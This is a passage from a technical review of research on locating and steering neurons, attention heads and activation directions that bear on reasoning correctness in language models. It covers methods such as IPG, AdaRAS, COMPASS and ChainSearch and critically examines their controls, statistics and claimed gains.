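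The gradient describes tiny changes, and removing a component is a large one. IPG therefore averages the gradient along a straight path from zero to the activation's actual value:

$$\text{IPG}_i = \sum_{t=1}^{T} h_{t,i} \int_0^1 \mathbb{E}_\tau\left[A\, \frac{\partial}{\partial h_{t,i}} \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t; \alpha h_t)\right] d\alpha$$

In practice, the method approximates the integral using ten points along the path. In theory, the scores of all the components in a layer add up to the difference in expected reward between the normal model and one with that layer set to zero. But the proof requires new solutions at each point on the path, while the working formula reuses solutions from the normal model. As written, the formula also includes only each activation's effect on the next token and leaves out effects that reach later tokens through attention. The scores are therefore estimates,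 which is why the tests below matter.

Finally, Li and colleagues average each component's score over a set of problems and multiply the activations of the components with the highest averages by a factor $\gamma$ at every token. In the worked examples for the two main models, $\gamma$ is 1.1 for the top 5% of neurons. "Neuron" here means one of the numbers in the residual stream after a layer, not a unit inside an MLP. A second version, IPG-SAE, scores and scales SAE features instead, and adds back what the autoencoder failed to reconstruct so the rest of the activation stays the same.

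### What happens without them

Removing the top-ranked components cut accuracy on MATH-500 from 63.0% to 28.8%, while removing random ones cut it only to 59.8%. To check for general damage, the researchers also tested the model on AlpacaEval, a set of everyday instructions. The score there fell from 12.11 to 10.81 without the top-ranked components and to 9.81 without random ones. A score of 12 can't fall very far, but the difference between the two tests is also large in proportion. Removing the top-ranked components lowered the MATH-500 score by 54% and the AlpacaEval score by 11%.

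But the random control is probably too easy. The removed components appear to be SAE features, since the paper calls them "features", its usual word for them. Only 32 of the Qwen autoencoder's 24,576 features are active at any token, so random features would be inactive at most tokens and removing them should do little. A harder control would remove random features that are active as often as the chosen ones. The IPG score also includes the activation as a factor, which favours strongly active components. The researchers compared IPG with choosing the most active neurons when they amplified components, but their ablation table has no such comparison.

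They also checked the ranking against a more direct measure of causal effect. They zeroed random groups of neurons while the model solved problems and noted which groups lowered accuracy most when zeroed. For Qwen, the overlap between the top 5% of neurons by IPG and the top 5% by this measure was 0.305, against 0.064 for random neurons. Three standard attribution methods, which score components by their effect on the model's own answer tokens, reached between 0.072 and 0.091. On the DeepSeek model, IPG reached 0.246 and none of the others exceeded 0.066. IPG clearly captures something that these methods miss, though about 70% of the neurons on one list are missing from the other. Some of that disagreement may come from the direct measure, since a neuron that has no effect on accuracy can be grouped with neurons that do.

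IPG selects fairly similar sets of neurons across subjects. The researchers compared its selections on four benchmarks using the Dice coefficient, which is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets with no neurons in common. The coefficient ranged from 0.50 to 0.69, compared with 0.08 to 0.14 for random sets.

### Amplifying the same components

If these components produce right answers, strengthening them might produce more right answers. The table gives accuracy in per cent. GSM8K contains school maths problems, AIME contains hard competition problems, and GPQA contains graduate-level science questions with four options.

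| Model and test | Unchanged | Random neurons | Most active neurons | IPG neurons | IPG-SAE features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, GSM8K | 82.41 | 82.86 | 82.56 | 84.61 | 84.76 |
| Qwen, MATH-500 | 63.00 | 63.20 | 63.40 | 65.80 | 66.00 |
| Qwen, AIME 2024 | 10.00 | 16.67 | 20.00 | 20.00 | 20.00 |
| Qwen, GPQA | 24.75 | 26.77 | 25.75 | 33.33 | 35.35 |
| Llama3.1-8B, GSM8K | 85.89 | 86.20 | 85.75 | 87.18 | 87.41 |
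| Llama3.1-8B, MATH-500 | 41.80 | 41.40 | 43.00 | 42.40 | 44.00 |
| Llama3.1-8B, AIME 2024 | 6.67 | 6.67 | 13.33 | 13.33 | 20.00 |
| Llama3.1-8B, GPQA | 23.23 | 27.78 | 25.25 | 27.27 | 29.80 |

IPG improves all eight scores, but random neurons also improve six of them. On GPQA, amplifying random neurons in Llama did slightly better than amplifying the ones IPG chose. The most convincing results are Qwen's on the two larger maths sets. On GSM8K, the IPG neurons added 29 right answers out of 1,319, compared with 6 for random neurons, and on MATH-500 they added 14 out of 500, compared with 1.

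AIME 2024 has only 30 problems. Qwen solved three unaided, five with random neurons amplified and six with the IPG neurons amplified, so the IPG neurons beat random ones by only one problem. The paper gives a 95% interval of ±3.17 points for Qwen's original score of 10%. With 30 problems, the uncertainty from which problems were on the test is about ±11 points, so the published interval must measure some narrower kind of variation. On GPQA, both models start at about 25%, the score expected from guessing, so a gain need not mean better reasoning about science.

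IPG's results also depend on the reward, which can be correctness alone or a separate reward model's score for the solution. In a comparison at one layer of Qwen, the reward model gave 65.80% on MATH-500 and 35.35% on GPQA, while correctness alone gave 64.20% and 26.77%. Random neurons also scored 26.77% on GPQA. A good part of the improvement therefore depends on the reward model's scores.

All these scores come from greedy decoding, in which the model always writes its most probable token. The researchers also tried sampling solutions and counting a problem as solved if any of eight was right. By this measure, amplifying the neurons raised Qwen's score from 93.83% to 94.77% on GSM8K and from 76.38% to 77.77% on MATH-500. The effect therefore isn't only a product of greedy decoding, though this test did not include random neurons for comparison.

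Neurons chosen on one test also raised scores on others, but not all of these gains are good evidence of transfer. Neurons chosen on MATH-500 raised Qwen's GSM8K score to 84.08%, nearly as much as neurons chosen on GSM8K itself, which is good evidence that the selection isn't specific to one test. The same neurons raised its score on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, from 11.58% to 21.34%. Neurons chosen on HumanEval raised its score on a commonsense test from 21.14% to 22.72%, but that test has five options per question, so the model was close to the 20% expected from guessing both before and after.

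The team also amplified the neurons identified in Qwen in the DeepSeek model, without repeating the attribution. MATH-500 rose from 60.60% to 63.80%, GSM8K from 75.21% to 78.01%, and AIME 2024 from five problems to nine. Li and colleagues conclude that training on a stronger model's solutions preserves the original reasoning mechanisms. The data don't fully support this conclusion, because the table includes no comparison with random neurons, and amplifying random neurons in Qwen raised its AIME score by two problems.

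### How the settings were chosen

Li and colleagues worked in layers 20 to 26 of Qwen and 22 to 28 of Llama. They measured the gain for different layers and numbers of neurons on MATH-500, and varied the number of features on GSM8K, where accuracy ranged from 82.94% with 10 features to 84.60% with 50. Both benchmarks are among the tests they report, and they describe no separate validation problems for choosing the layers or the numbers of neurons and features. In their method, the problems used for attribution can also be part or all of a benchmark.

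Tuning on the test itself inflates results most when the test is small. Suppose that an intervention does nothing and the true accuracy on a 30-problem test stays at 10%. The chance of solving six or more in one attempt is about 7%. If someone tries seven layers and reports the best, and the seven results are independent, the chance rises to

$$1 - (1-0.073)^7 \approx 0.41$$

Results for neighbouring layers are not independent, so 41% is too high, but the true figure is well above 7%. Li and colleagues also tuned the competing methods, so comparisons between methods are fairer than comparisons with the unchanged model. However, the random scores are averages over several draws, some of which presumably beat the average.

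### Why removal does more than amplification

Removing the chosen components lowered the MATH-500 score by 34 points, and amplifying them raised it by about 3. Ma and colleagues saw the same imbalance with calculation heads. Li and colleagues also saw it when they replaced the reward for correctness with one for harmlessness in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. Amplifying the chosen neurons raised the share of harmless replies from 89.52% to 90.27%, and weakening them lowered it to 85.81%. Li and colleagues don't explain the imbalance, but there are several likely reasons.

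One is simply the size of the change. Removal changes an activation by 100%, and a factor of 1.1 changes it by 10%. If the expected reward changed in proportion, the effect would be

$$\Delta J \approx (\gamma - 1)\sum_{i \in P} S_i$$

where $P$ is the chosen set and $S_i$ the average score of component $i$. A loss of 34.2 points at $\gamma = 0$ then predicts a gain of 3.4 points at $\gamma = 1.1$, not far from the 2.8 that the IPG neurons achieved. This is only a rough check, because the removed set and the amplified set may differ. And the proportion must break down somewhere, since a factor of 3 would predict an accuracy above 100%.

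Long solutions also magnify damage. Suppose a solution is right only if all of its 46 steps are right, and each step succeeds 99% of the time. The model then solves $0.99^{46} = 63\%$ of the problems. Lowering the reliability of each step to 97.3% would reduce that to 28.8%, so a large fall in accuracy can result from slight damage to every step. The reliability of each step could improve by at most one percentage point.

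A third reason is that a component can be necessary for right answers without being the cause of wrong ones. If the model fails because it misread the problem, strengthening its arithmetic will make it reach the wrong answer more reliably.

One of the paper's checks supports this last explanation. On GSM8K, the researchers tried different starting points for the path in the IPG formula. When the path started from zero or from the average activation, suppressing the selected neurons reduced accuracy to between 10.69% and 21.15%. When it started from random noise, suppressing the selected neurons left accuracy at 78.16%, so these neurons mattered far less. Yet amplifying them raised accuracy to 84.00%, almost as high as the 84.60% obtained with the zero starting point. The standard attribution methods show a similar pattern. One of them, AttnLRP, barely beat chance at finding neurons whose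 removal hurts accuracy, but still achieved more than half of IPG's gain on GSM8K. An improvement after amplification is thus weak evidence that a method has found the components behind right answers. Ablation distinguishes good selections from bad ones much better, but it doesn't improve the model.

### Neurons that differ between success and failure

*Identifying and Transferring Reasoning-Critical Neurons* (Dong, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compares right and wrong solutions directly, without a causal estimate. Its method, AdaRAS, works on MLP neurons, mainly in Qwen3-1.7B. The researchers sample several solutions to each problem, pair right ones with wrong ones, and score each neuron by the difference in its mean activation, taken over all tokens of each solution. Because both solutions in a pair address the same problem, the score can't come from differences in difficulty between problems,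 but it could still come from differences in length or style between right and wrong solutions.

AdaRAS then keeps only neurons whose average is positive in correct solutions and negative in wrong ones, or the reverse. It takes the 50 with the largest differences, about 0.03% of all neurons, and adds a multiple of each difference to the neuron's activation at every token. In early experiments, this also made some correct answers wrong. The researchers therefore trained a small classifier to predict failure from the activations on the prompt, and they steer only when it predicts failure. Its AUROC on AIME problems was 0.83. The decision to steer comes before the model has written anything and applies to the whole solution, unlike the token-by-token decisions in the work on attention heads.

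The main gains are 13.0 points on AIME 2024 and 13.6 on AIME 2025. The next table converts the paper's percentages into numbers of problems solved. The random condition steers the same model using randomly chosen neurons, and the paper reports it for two tests.

| Test | Problems | Unsteered | Random neurons | AdaRAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 23 | 11 | 8 | 14 |
| AIME 2025 | 22 | 9 | 6 | 12 |
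| Other AIME years | 150 | 71 | not reported | 79 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 424 | not reported | 432 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 1,165 | not reported | 1,175 |
| MBPP (programming) | 378 | 260 | not reported | 273 |

Each headline gain amounts to three more problems solved. Steering random neurons made the model worse on both tests, so the choice of neurons evidently matters. This control is more favourable to AdaRAS than the corresponding one was to IPG. The finer parts of the design are harder to judge, because removing the classifier lowered the score by only one problem on AIME 2024 and two on AIME 2025. Dong and colleagues also searched for the best steering strength, and they do not describe using a separate set of problems for that search.

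Two further results make the AIME gains look fragile. First, removing the phrase "Let's think step by step" from the prompt affected the unsteered model's score about as much as steering did, lowering it from 11 problems to 7 on AIME 2024 and raising it from 9 to 11 on AIME 2025. Second, without the phrase, AdaRAS still added three problems on AIME 2024 but none on AIME 2025.

The second result concerns greedy decoding, which all the main scores use. For a larger model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, AdaRAS raised greedy accuracy from 56.52% to 65.22% on AIME 2024 and from 63.64% to 77.27% on AIME 2025. The researchers then repeated the test with the sampling settings that Qwen's developers recommend, averaging four runs. With these settings, the model reached 60.87% and 75.00% without steering, and AdaRAS added only about one point to each score, less than the spread between runs. For this model,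 most of the gain under greedy decoding made up for a decoding method that suited it badly.

The neurons do seem to carry over between tasks. In all seven tests of this, including four on programming, neurons found with 15 AIME problems worked as well as neurons chosen for each benchmark, or up to 1.4 points better. In Qwen3-14B, AdaRAS solved one more problem on AIME 2025 and no more on AIME 2024.

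### Neurons as warning signals

AdaRAS treats every wrong answer as the same kind of failure. *NeuReasoner* (Dong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), by an unrelated team, separates three kinds: a mistake within a step, going back and forth between similar attempts without progress, and spending too long on an easy question. For each kind, it looks for a group of neurons and attention heads in the model's middle layer. It scores each component by its contribution to the logit of the token the model wrote, and keeps those that rank near the top at every token of the relevant stretch, such as the faulty step.

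The components for faulty steps and for overthinking were mostly in the MLP, and those for going in circles were mostly attention heads. Their activity spiked sharply during faulty steps and rose and fell periodically when the model was stuck. It soon collapsed on easy questions but stayed high on hard ones. The researchers summarise these patterns with a Fourier transform, which splits a signal into slow and fast oscillations, and train small classifiers to recognise them during generation.

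NeuReasoner corrects failures by inserting text, without changing any activations. When a classifier detects one of the first two failures, the system inserts a special token. The researchers fine-tuned the whole model beforehand to respond to this token by diagnosing and correcting its last steps. For overthinking, the system inserts a sentence stating that the thinking is finished. It uses the neurons only to detect failures, so even complete success would not show that the neurons cause them.

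Across six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, accuracy rose by 0.3 to 7.8 points on the five benchmarks in the main table, and solutions became 20% to 63% shorter. The 27.0% gain reported in the paper's abstract is a relative increase, from 28.9% to 36.7% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B on AIME 2025. On MATH-500, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B improved from 93.3% to 96.3% and used 1,318 tokens per solution instead of 2,337.

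Fine-tuning alone did not raise accuracy. With all the classifiers switched off, the fine-tuned 32B model scored 93.5% on MATH-500, about the same as the original model. Without the classifier for faulty steps, it scored 94.5%. Without the one for overthinking, it still scored 95.8%, but its solutions grew to 2,389 tokens. These comparisons are less reliable on GPQA because two of the paper's tables give different scores, 62.3% and 66.2%, for the same complete system.

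So the classifiers clearly contribute, but these tests cannot show that the choice of neurons matters. A prompt to re-examine the last few steps might help at almost any point in a solution. Dong and colleagues would have to compare their system with one that inserts the special tokens equally often but at random points, and with one whose classifiers read randomly chosen neurons from the same layer.

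## Directions that separate correct from incorrect attempts

AdaRAS adjusts individual neurons according to how much their activity differs between right and wrong solutions. Comparing whole activation vectors in the same way gives a direction. If that direction represents correctness, steering a model along it should make the model right more often. Two papers from October 2026 tested this. In one, steering eight attention heads raised a model's score on school maths problems by 17 points. In the other, a small model trained on an arithmetic game contained directions that predicted its success very well, but adding them to its activations did not reliably help. Both experiments build on a 2023 method for making models more truthful.

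### Steering the heads where truth is easiest to read

In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) studied LLaMA-7B, an early open model, using TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions on which many people hold false beliefs. Each question comes with true and false answers, giving 5,918 question-answer pairs. They ran each pair through the model, recorded the output of every attention head at the last token, and trained one probe per head to tell true answers from false ones. Many probes did no better than guessing. The best one, on a head in layer 14, was right for 83.3% of held-out pairs, where guessing would give 50%.

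Their method, ITI, ranks the heads by probe accuracy and shifts the output of the top ones (48 in the setting they chose) at every token the model writes:

$$a_h \leftarrow a_h + \alpha\,\sigma_h\,\theta_h$$

Here $a_h$ is the output of head $h$, $\theta_h$ is a direction of length 1, and $\sigma_h$ is the standard deviation of the head's activations along that direction. The strength $\alpha$ is therefore in units of standard deviations, so the same value shifts every head by a comparable amount.

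The main score on TruthfulQA counts answers that are both true and informative, since a model could otherwise get full marks by always declining to comment. ITI raised this score from 32.5% to 65.1% for Alpaca, a version of LLaMA-7B trained to follow instructions. For LLaMA-7B, using 5% of the questions, ITI raised it from 30.5% to 43.5%. A prompt with example answers raised it to 49.5%, and the two together raised it to 51.4%. Stronger steering made the model reply "I have no comment" more often.

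This early experiment suggested that the direction a probe learns for separating true answers from false ones may not be the best direction for steering. Using the probe's direction for $\theta_h$ raised LLaMA-7B's score by 4.3 points, while using the simpler difference between the average activations for true and false answers raised it by 11.8. A random direction raised it by 0.7.

### Choosing heads by their push on the first token

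*COMPASS* (Dutta, Thopalli and Narayanaswamy, 2026) keeps ITI's steering rule but chooses the heads differently. Its labels also come from the model's own attempts. For each training problem, the researchers prompt the model for a direct answer, save every head's activation at the last prompt token, before the model writes anything, and then grade the reply. For GSM8K they use 800 problems the model got right and 800 it got wrong. Each head's correctness direction $\theta_h$ is its average activation before right replies minus its average activation before wrong ones, rescaled to length 1.

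Such a direction exists for every head, including heads that have no influence on the answer. COMPASS therefore scores each head by what steering it would do to the first token of the reply. Let $p_+$ be the distribution of first tokens in right replies and $p_-$ the distribution in wrong ones. The score is

$$s_h = (p_+ - p_-)^\top\, W_U\, W_O^h\, \sigma_h \theta_h$$

Read from right to left, the formula starts with a push of one standard deviation. The head's output matrix $W_O^h$ turns the push into a change in the residual stream, and the unembedding matrix $W_U$ turns that into a change in the logits. The formula then weights each token's logit change by how much more often the token begins a correct reply than an incorrect one.

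In the data the paper plots, right replies tend to open with "To", as in "To find the total", and wrong ones with a dollar sign. Suppose, using made-up percentages, that "To" opens 60% of right replies and 20% of wrong ones, while a dollar sign opens 10% of right replies and 40% of wrong ones. A head that raises the logit of "To" by 0.5 and lowers that of the dollar sign by 0.2 scores $0.4 \times 0.5 + (-0.3) \times (-0.2) = 0.26$. A head that changes neither logit scores zero, even if its activations perfectly separate right from wrong attempts.

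The score ignores what later layers do to a head's output, so it can't fairly compare heads at different depths. The researchers steer the eight best heads in a band of late layers, where the scores are highest. They choose the band and the steering strength on 300 problems that they use for nothing else, a precaution missing from the work on neurons. In the paper's plotted comparison, the best band was the last layer alone for Llama-3.1-8B and the last two layers for Qwen3-4B. The strengths were about 16 and 26 standard deviations, which puts the steered heads far outside their normal range.

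### What COMPASS gained

The table gives accuracy in per cent. SVAMP contains one-step arithmetic word problems, GSM-Plus contains altered GSM8K problems, and HARP contains problems from US maths competitions. For GSM-Plus and HARP, the researchers reused the heads and strengths they had chosen on GSM8K and on MATH, the larger collection that MATH-500 comes from.

| Model and test | Direct-answer prompt | COMPASS | Chain-of-thought prompt |
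|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 66.8 | 83.7 | 83.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 76.2 | 89.8 | 92.3 |
| Gemma4-12B, GSM8K | 49.4 | 88.0 | 96.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SVAMP | 81.0 | 85.7 | 85.0 |
| Gemma4-12B, SVAMP | 74.7 | 79.3 | 94.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH-500 | 42.4 | 45.2 | 47.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, GSM-Plus | 65.6 | 80.4 | 84.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, HARP | 21.5 | 22.7 | 27.1 |

The paper's abstract gives an average gain of 16 points on GSM8K, but the three gains in its results are 16.9, 13.6 and 38.6 points, which average 23.0. Neither leaving out Gemma (15.3) nor averaging over all nine combinations of model and test in the main table (13.9) explains the figure.

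Choosing heads by probe accuracy, as ITI does, worked far less well on the same models, so the heads where probes best detect correctness were evidently poor places to steer. This method raised Llama's GSM8K score to 73.8%, but it cut Llama's MATH-500 score from 42.4% to 23.6% and Qwen's SVAMP score from 81.0% to 44.3%.

Dutta and colleagues also tested whether their choice of heads and direction matters. On MATH-500, Llama scored 45.0% with the selected heads and the correctness direction, 41.1% with random heads from the same layers, 39.7% with a random direction in the selected heads, and 40.8% without steering. Both the heads and the direction therefore seem to matter, but the 4.2-point gain over no steering is only 21 of 500 problems. In the main table, the unsteered score is higher and the gain is 2.8 points, the smallest for any combination of model and benchmark. They report no random-head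 or random-direction test on GSM8K, where a real difference would be much easier to see.

Reversing the sign had a much larger effect. On GSM8K, Llama scored 65.0% without steering, 82.9% when the researchers added the direction and 46.8% when they subtracted it. Qwen's corresponding scores on MATH-500 were 53.8%, 77.6% and 28.0%.

Steering only the top-ranked head raised Llama's GSM8K score from 65.0% to 75.1%, more than half of the gain from steering all eight. Two heads gave 80.4%, four gave 81.9% and eight gave 83.7%. The strength per head stayed the same, so steering one head was also a weaker intervention overall than steering eight. Steering that head more strongly might have raised the score further.

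### An arithmetic game with a label for every state

In *COMPASS*, each attempt has one label, right or wrong, and the researchers read the model only before it starts writing. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) created a game called ChainSearch to follow correctness through the whole solution. The model has to combine six numbers by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division to reach a target. It writes down each move and the numbers left after it, writes "BACK" when it abandons an attempt and returns to an earlier state, and ends with an expression for the target.

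A program can check at any point whether the target is still reachable. With the numbers 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75 and the target 425, multiplying 10 by 50 is a good first move, because subtracting 75 from the result gives 425. After a move that puts the target out of reach, the model has to go back. Each state therefore has one label for whether the target is reachable and another for whether the final expression is right. However, the paper's example of a dead end is wrong. It gives multiplying 6 by 75, which makes 450, but the target is still reachable because 450 − (3 × 10 − 50 ÷ 10) = 425. The error may be only in the illustration. If the labelling program made the same error, some reachability labels would be wrong, but the labels for the final expression would not be affected.

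Nwadike and colleagues trained a transformer with 3 million parameters and four layers on such solutions. The model produced a correct final expression for 71.1% of 9,000 test problems. They then collected 115,367 of its solutions to new problems and trained probes on its attention heads, MLPs and residual stream at many points in each solution. They kept problems with the same target together when splitting the data, because similar problems can have nearly identical solutions.

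The probes predicted the final outcome better than chance early in the solution, and their AUROC rose to about 0.94 by the end. A system could use this signal to decide when to stop reasoning. The timing is worse for steering, because the signal is clearest when the search is almost over. By then, a probe may only be detecting whether the model has already found the target.

### Steering the game-playing model

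The researchers tried three kinds of steering vector. The first was the probe's direction, and the second was the difference between average activations in right and wrong solutions. They optimised the third directly to make a correct final expression as likely as possible after the text the model had already written. If the first two failed only because they were poor estimates of a useful direction, the third might have succeeded.

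They ran the model on the same problems with and without steering and counted the answers that changed. The table covers three of the tests on attention heads, each with 256 problems. The most answers that any setting in this comparison repaired was five. The last column gives an approximate 95% range for the change in accuracy.

| Steering vector | Answers repaired | Answers broken | Net change (points) | 95% range |
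|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 5 | 4 | +0.4 | −1.9 to +2.7 |
| Direct optimisation | 5 | 3 | +0.8 | −1.4 to +2.9 |
| Probe direction, all 22 heads | 3 | 7 | −1.6 | −4.0 to +0.9 |

The ranges follow from the formulas

$$\text{change} = \frac{b-c}{n}, \qquad \text{standard error} \approx \frac{\sqrt{b+c}}{n}$$

where steering repairs $b$ answers and breaks $c$ out of $n$. All three ranges include zero.

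A sample of 256 problems can miss small effects. If steering turns four correct answers wrong, it has to raise overall accuracy by about 5 percentage points for a standard significance test to have an 80% chance of detecting the gain. With 512 problems, which the researchers used in some other tests, it has to raise accuracy by about 3 points. The smallest gain that COMPASS achieved on GSM8K was 13.6 points, or 35 more correct answers out of 256. A test on 256 problems would almost certainly detect a gain that large but could easily miss one of one or two points. Nwadike and colleagues intended these samples as a first check, to decide whether any effect was worth testing on all 16,114 held-out problems.

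A model with 71% accuracy gets about 74 of 256 problems wrong, which left plenty of room for improvement. The vectors did change the length of solutions and how often the model backtracked. Steering at several points in each solution changed more answers, but mostly for the worse. Choosing heads by how well they separated right from wrong solutions gave no consistent advantage over choosing them at random, and neither sign of the vector was consistently better. The experiment on steering strength used only 16 validation problems per setting, which is too few to find the best strength reliably.

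### The same failure in larger models

*A Heckler in the Hidden State* (Miglani, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the ChainSearch model's small size does not explain its failure, even though it is more than a thousand times smaller than the models in *COMPASS*. The study used diffusion language models for programming, which fill in and revise a whole program over several rounds instead of writing it token by token. Such a model could in principle still fix a program after its activations have begun to reveal that the program is wrong.

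For DiffuCoder-7B, a difference-of-means direction ranked a passing program above a failing one for the same problem about 84% of the time, though on only 19 problems. Ranking by the model's own confidence worked almost as well. Small edits, such as replacing "<" with "<=", lowered the figure to 67%. This is still above the 50% expected by chance, so the direction reflected more than the general style of the code.

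Steering towards "pass" nevertheless lowered the share of programs that passed from 43.3% to 38.8%. Steering towards "fail" lowered it to 29.8%, and steering in random directions gave an average of 42.9%. In a second experiment with 30 tasks, the model solved 15 without steering, 14 when steered towards "pass" and 5 when steered towards "fail". It also solved 5 when steered with a directly optimised vector. Thirty tasks are too few to rule out a modest benefit. Still, the result matters for interpreting COMPASS's reversed-sign test, because it suggests that reversing a direction can do great damage even when adding it brings no benefit.

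Miglani and colleagues suggest that knowing only whether a program is right or wrong is not enough to repair it. One program needs a different boundary condition, another lacks an update inside a loop, and a third uses the wrong algorithm. No single change to the activations would fix all three. The same holds in ChainSearch, where the best next move depends on the numbers and the target. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) reports another case, in medical questions, where a probe could recognise one type of failure with more than 80% accuracy but adding a fixed vector did not correct it. The paper's explanation is that the direction doesn't correspond to any coherent set of output tokens.

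COMPASS selects heads for their effect on output tokens, so its success is consistent with this explanation. That success still needs explaining, though, because a solution to a maths problem can go wrong in as many ways as a program can.

### More working or better working?

One change, writing out the steps, would help with almost any maths problem if the model is trying to answer without working. COMPASS prompts its models to answer without working, asking Llama for the answer "directly" and telling Qwen "Do not show any working or explanation." Steering makes the models show their working anyway. On GSM8K, the average reply grew from 93 to 143 tokens for Llama and from 68 to 138 for Qwen. In one example about milk from 30 sheep, the unsteered Llama answers only "15 kg." The steered Llama begins "To find the total milk collected", adds up the milk from each half of the flock and gets the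 right answer.

Dutta and colleagues say that steering makes the model start deriving an answer. It is not yet known whether that derivation is any better than one the model would write on request. If it isn't, the two October papers don't conflict, because the ChainSearch model always writes out its working, and a vector that makes a model do so wouldn't help it.

The COMPASS results fit this account. The gains from COMPASS usually rise and fall with the gains from a chain-of-thought prompt, though for Gemma on SVAMP, COMPASS gains much less than the prompt does. COMPASS never clearly beats the prompt. Its lead of 0.3 points for Llama on GSM8K is four problems out of 1,319, and its lead on SVAMP is two out of 300. A method that improved the working itself could have gone well beyond the prompt.

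A rough calculation shows that the Llama result requires no improvement in the working. If a share $q$ of the replies contain working, overall accuracy is

$$\text{accuracy} = q\,a_{\text{working}} + (1-q)\,a_{\text{bare}}$$

The chain-of-thought prompt result suggests that $a_{\text{working}}$ is about 83.4%. *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (He, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) provides an estimate for $a_{\text{bare}}$. With its direct-answer prompt, the same model scored 24.5% on GSM8K and wrote 17 tokens per reply. Given these two estimates, Llama's unsteered accuracy of 66.8% implies that about 72% of its replies already contained working. Reply lengths give a similar figure. If replies with working average 143 tokens and bare ones 17, an overall average of 93 means that about 60% contained working. If every reply contained working,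 accuracy would rise to 83.4%, almost exactly what COMPASS achieved. The two studies used different prompts, so this only shows that the explanation is plausible. Counting the replies that contain working, with and without steering, would test it directly.

The way COMPASS computes its direction also makes this outcome likely. If some replies to the direct-answer prompt contain working and those replies are right more often, then comparing right with wrong replies partly compares replies with working to replies without it, so the difference of means may capture whether the model is about to start a derivation. It could also capture the problem's difficulty, because each problem appears only once, as either right or wrong. In a similar case, *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) found that prompt length alone predicted better than chance whether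 a model's program would pass its tests, and had to remove the linear effect of length before testing its probe.

The position of the steered heads gives a stronger argument. When they are all in the last layer, as in the band plotted for Llama, no later attention layer can carry the change to other tokens, so the vector can alter which token the model writes but not directly what the network computes at later tokens. Any improvement in later steps has to come from the text itself. Heads this close to the output are better placed to start a derivation than to carry it out, although COMPASS is subtitled "Finding Where Reasoning Lives in Language Models".

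The control tests in *COMPASS* can't show whether the direction improves the model's reasoning or only gets the model to write its reasoning down. Replacing the heads or the direction with random ones removes most of the push towards "To", and reversing the sign turns it into a push away from "To". Accuracy should fall in each case under either explanation.

### Forcing the first token

*COMPASS* doesn't report the obvious control, which is to start each reply with "To" and let the model continue without changing its activations. It also doesn't report what happens when steering is combined with a chain-of-thought prompt. If steering only makes the model write out its working, it should add little when the prompt already does that. Other researchers have run close equivalents of both tests.

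In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a steering vector for one layer at a time while keeping the rest of the model frozen. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a vector in the last layer raised average accuracy on six maths benchmarks from 14.3% to 29.4%. The vector made the token "To" more likely, mainly at the start of the reply. Adding "To" to the prompt of the unmodified model raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain.

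In Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, the last-layer vector mainly promoted the token "Step". When the model always wrote its most probable token, starting the reply with "Step" worked better than using the vector. Sinii and colleagues think this is because the vector's effect can't be limited to the first token and also disturbs later ones. COMPASS may have the same drawback, because it takes its steering rule from ITI, which acts at every token.

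He and colleagues provide evidence for the other test. They looked for the SAE features whose activity differed most between a direct-answer prompt and a chain-of-thought prompt, then boosted the chosen feature only at the first step of the reply. The table gives GSM8K accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Direct prompt | Direct, steered | Chain of thought | Chain of thought, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
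| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.5 | 73.3 | 79.3 | 84.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 46.7 | 88.8 | 96.1 | 96.5 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 7.9 | 60.6 | 59.7 | 59.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 34.5 | 60.0 | 61.1 | 62.5 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 8.4 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 82.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 18.2 | 70.9 | 92.7 | 92.8 |

Steering added 47.9 points on average with the direct prompt and 1.9 with the chain-of-thought prompt, so most of the benefit was available by asking the model to show its working. Steering might also improve the working itself in some models, since Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B gained almost 5 points with the chain-of-thought prompt. He and colleagues argue that their features do more than control wording, partly because suppressing them lowered accuracy even with a chain-of-thought prompt.

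A change at the start of a response can affect the rest of it. On GSM8K, *Beyond the Opening* (2026) found that reasoning that began with "Okay" or "Alright" was longer than reasoning that began with "To" or "First". The difference remained when the experimenters forced the first token, so the token itself affects the length. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) found that steering only at the start, sometimes for a single token, often kept much of the effect of steering throughout and did less harm to the model's other abilities.

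Steering may still do more than change how a reply begins. In Sinii and colleagues' experiment, the best vectors in the middle layers of the Qwen model reached about 40%, compared with 29.4% from the last layer, and a forced "To" would not explain that. But those vectors were trained with rewards for right answers, whereas COMPASS and ChainSearch's difference-of-means vectors come from comparing average activations.

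COMPASS does not test the effect of forcing the word "To" alone, which would be an easy control. If that raised Llama's GSM8K accuracy from 66.8% to about 83%, the eight heads would have no advantage over a single word. If accuracy stayed well below 83%, the heads would have to be affecting the choice of later tokens in a way that helps the derivation.

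## Features and directions for backtracking, checking and length

A fixed vector should steer a habit such as double-checking more easily than it corrects mistakes, because the habit looks much the same from one problem to the next, while each mistake needs a different correction. These habits are most pronounced in reasoning models, which developers train to write a long chain of thought, with doubts and second attempts, before answering. Much of that text seems not to change the answer. Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, collected about 9,400 solutions from three reasoning models with 32 billion parameters. In 87% of them, the model proposed only one distinct answer, but stated it five to nine times on average, depending on the model.

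### A vector for each habit

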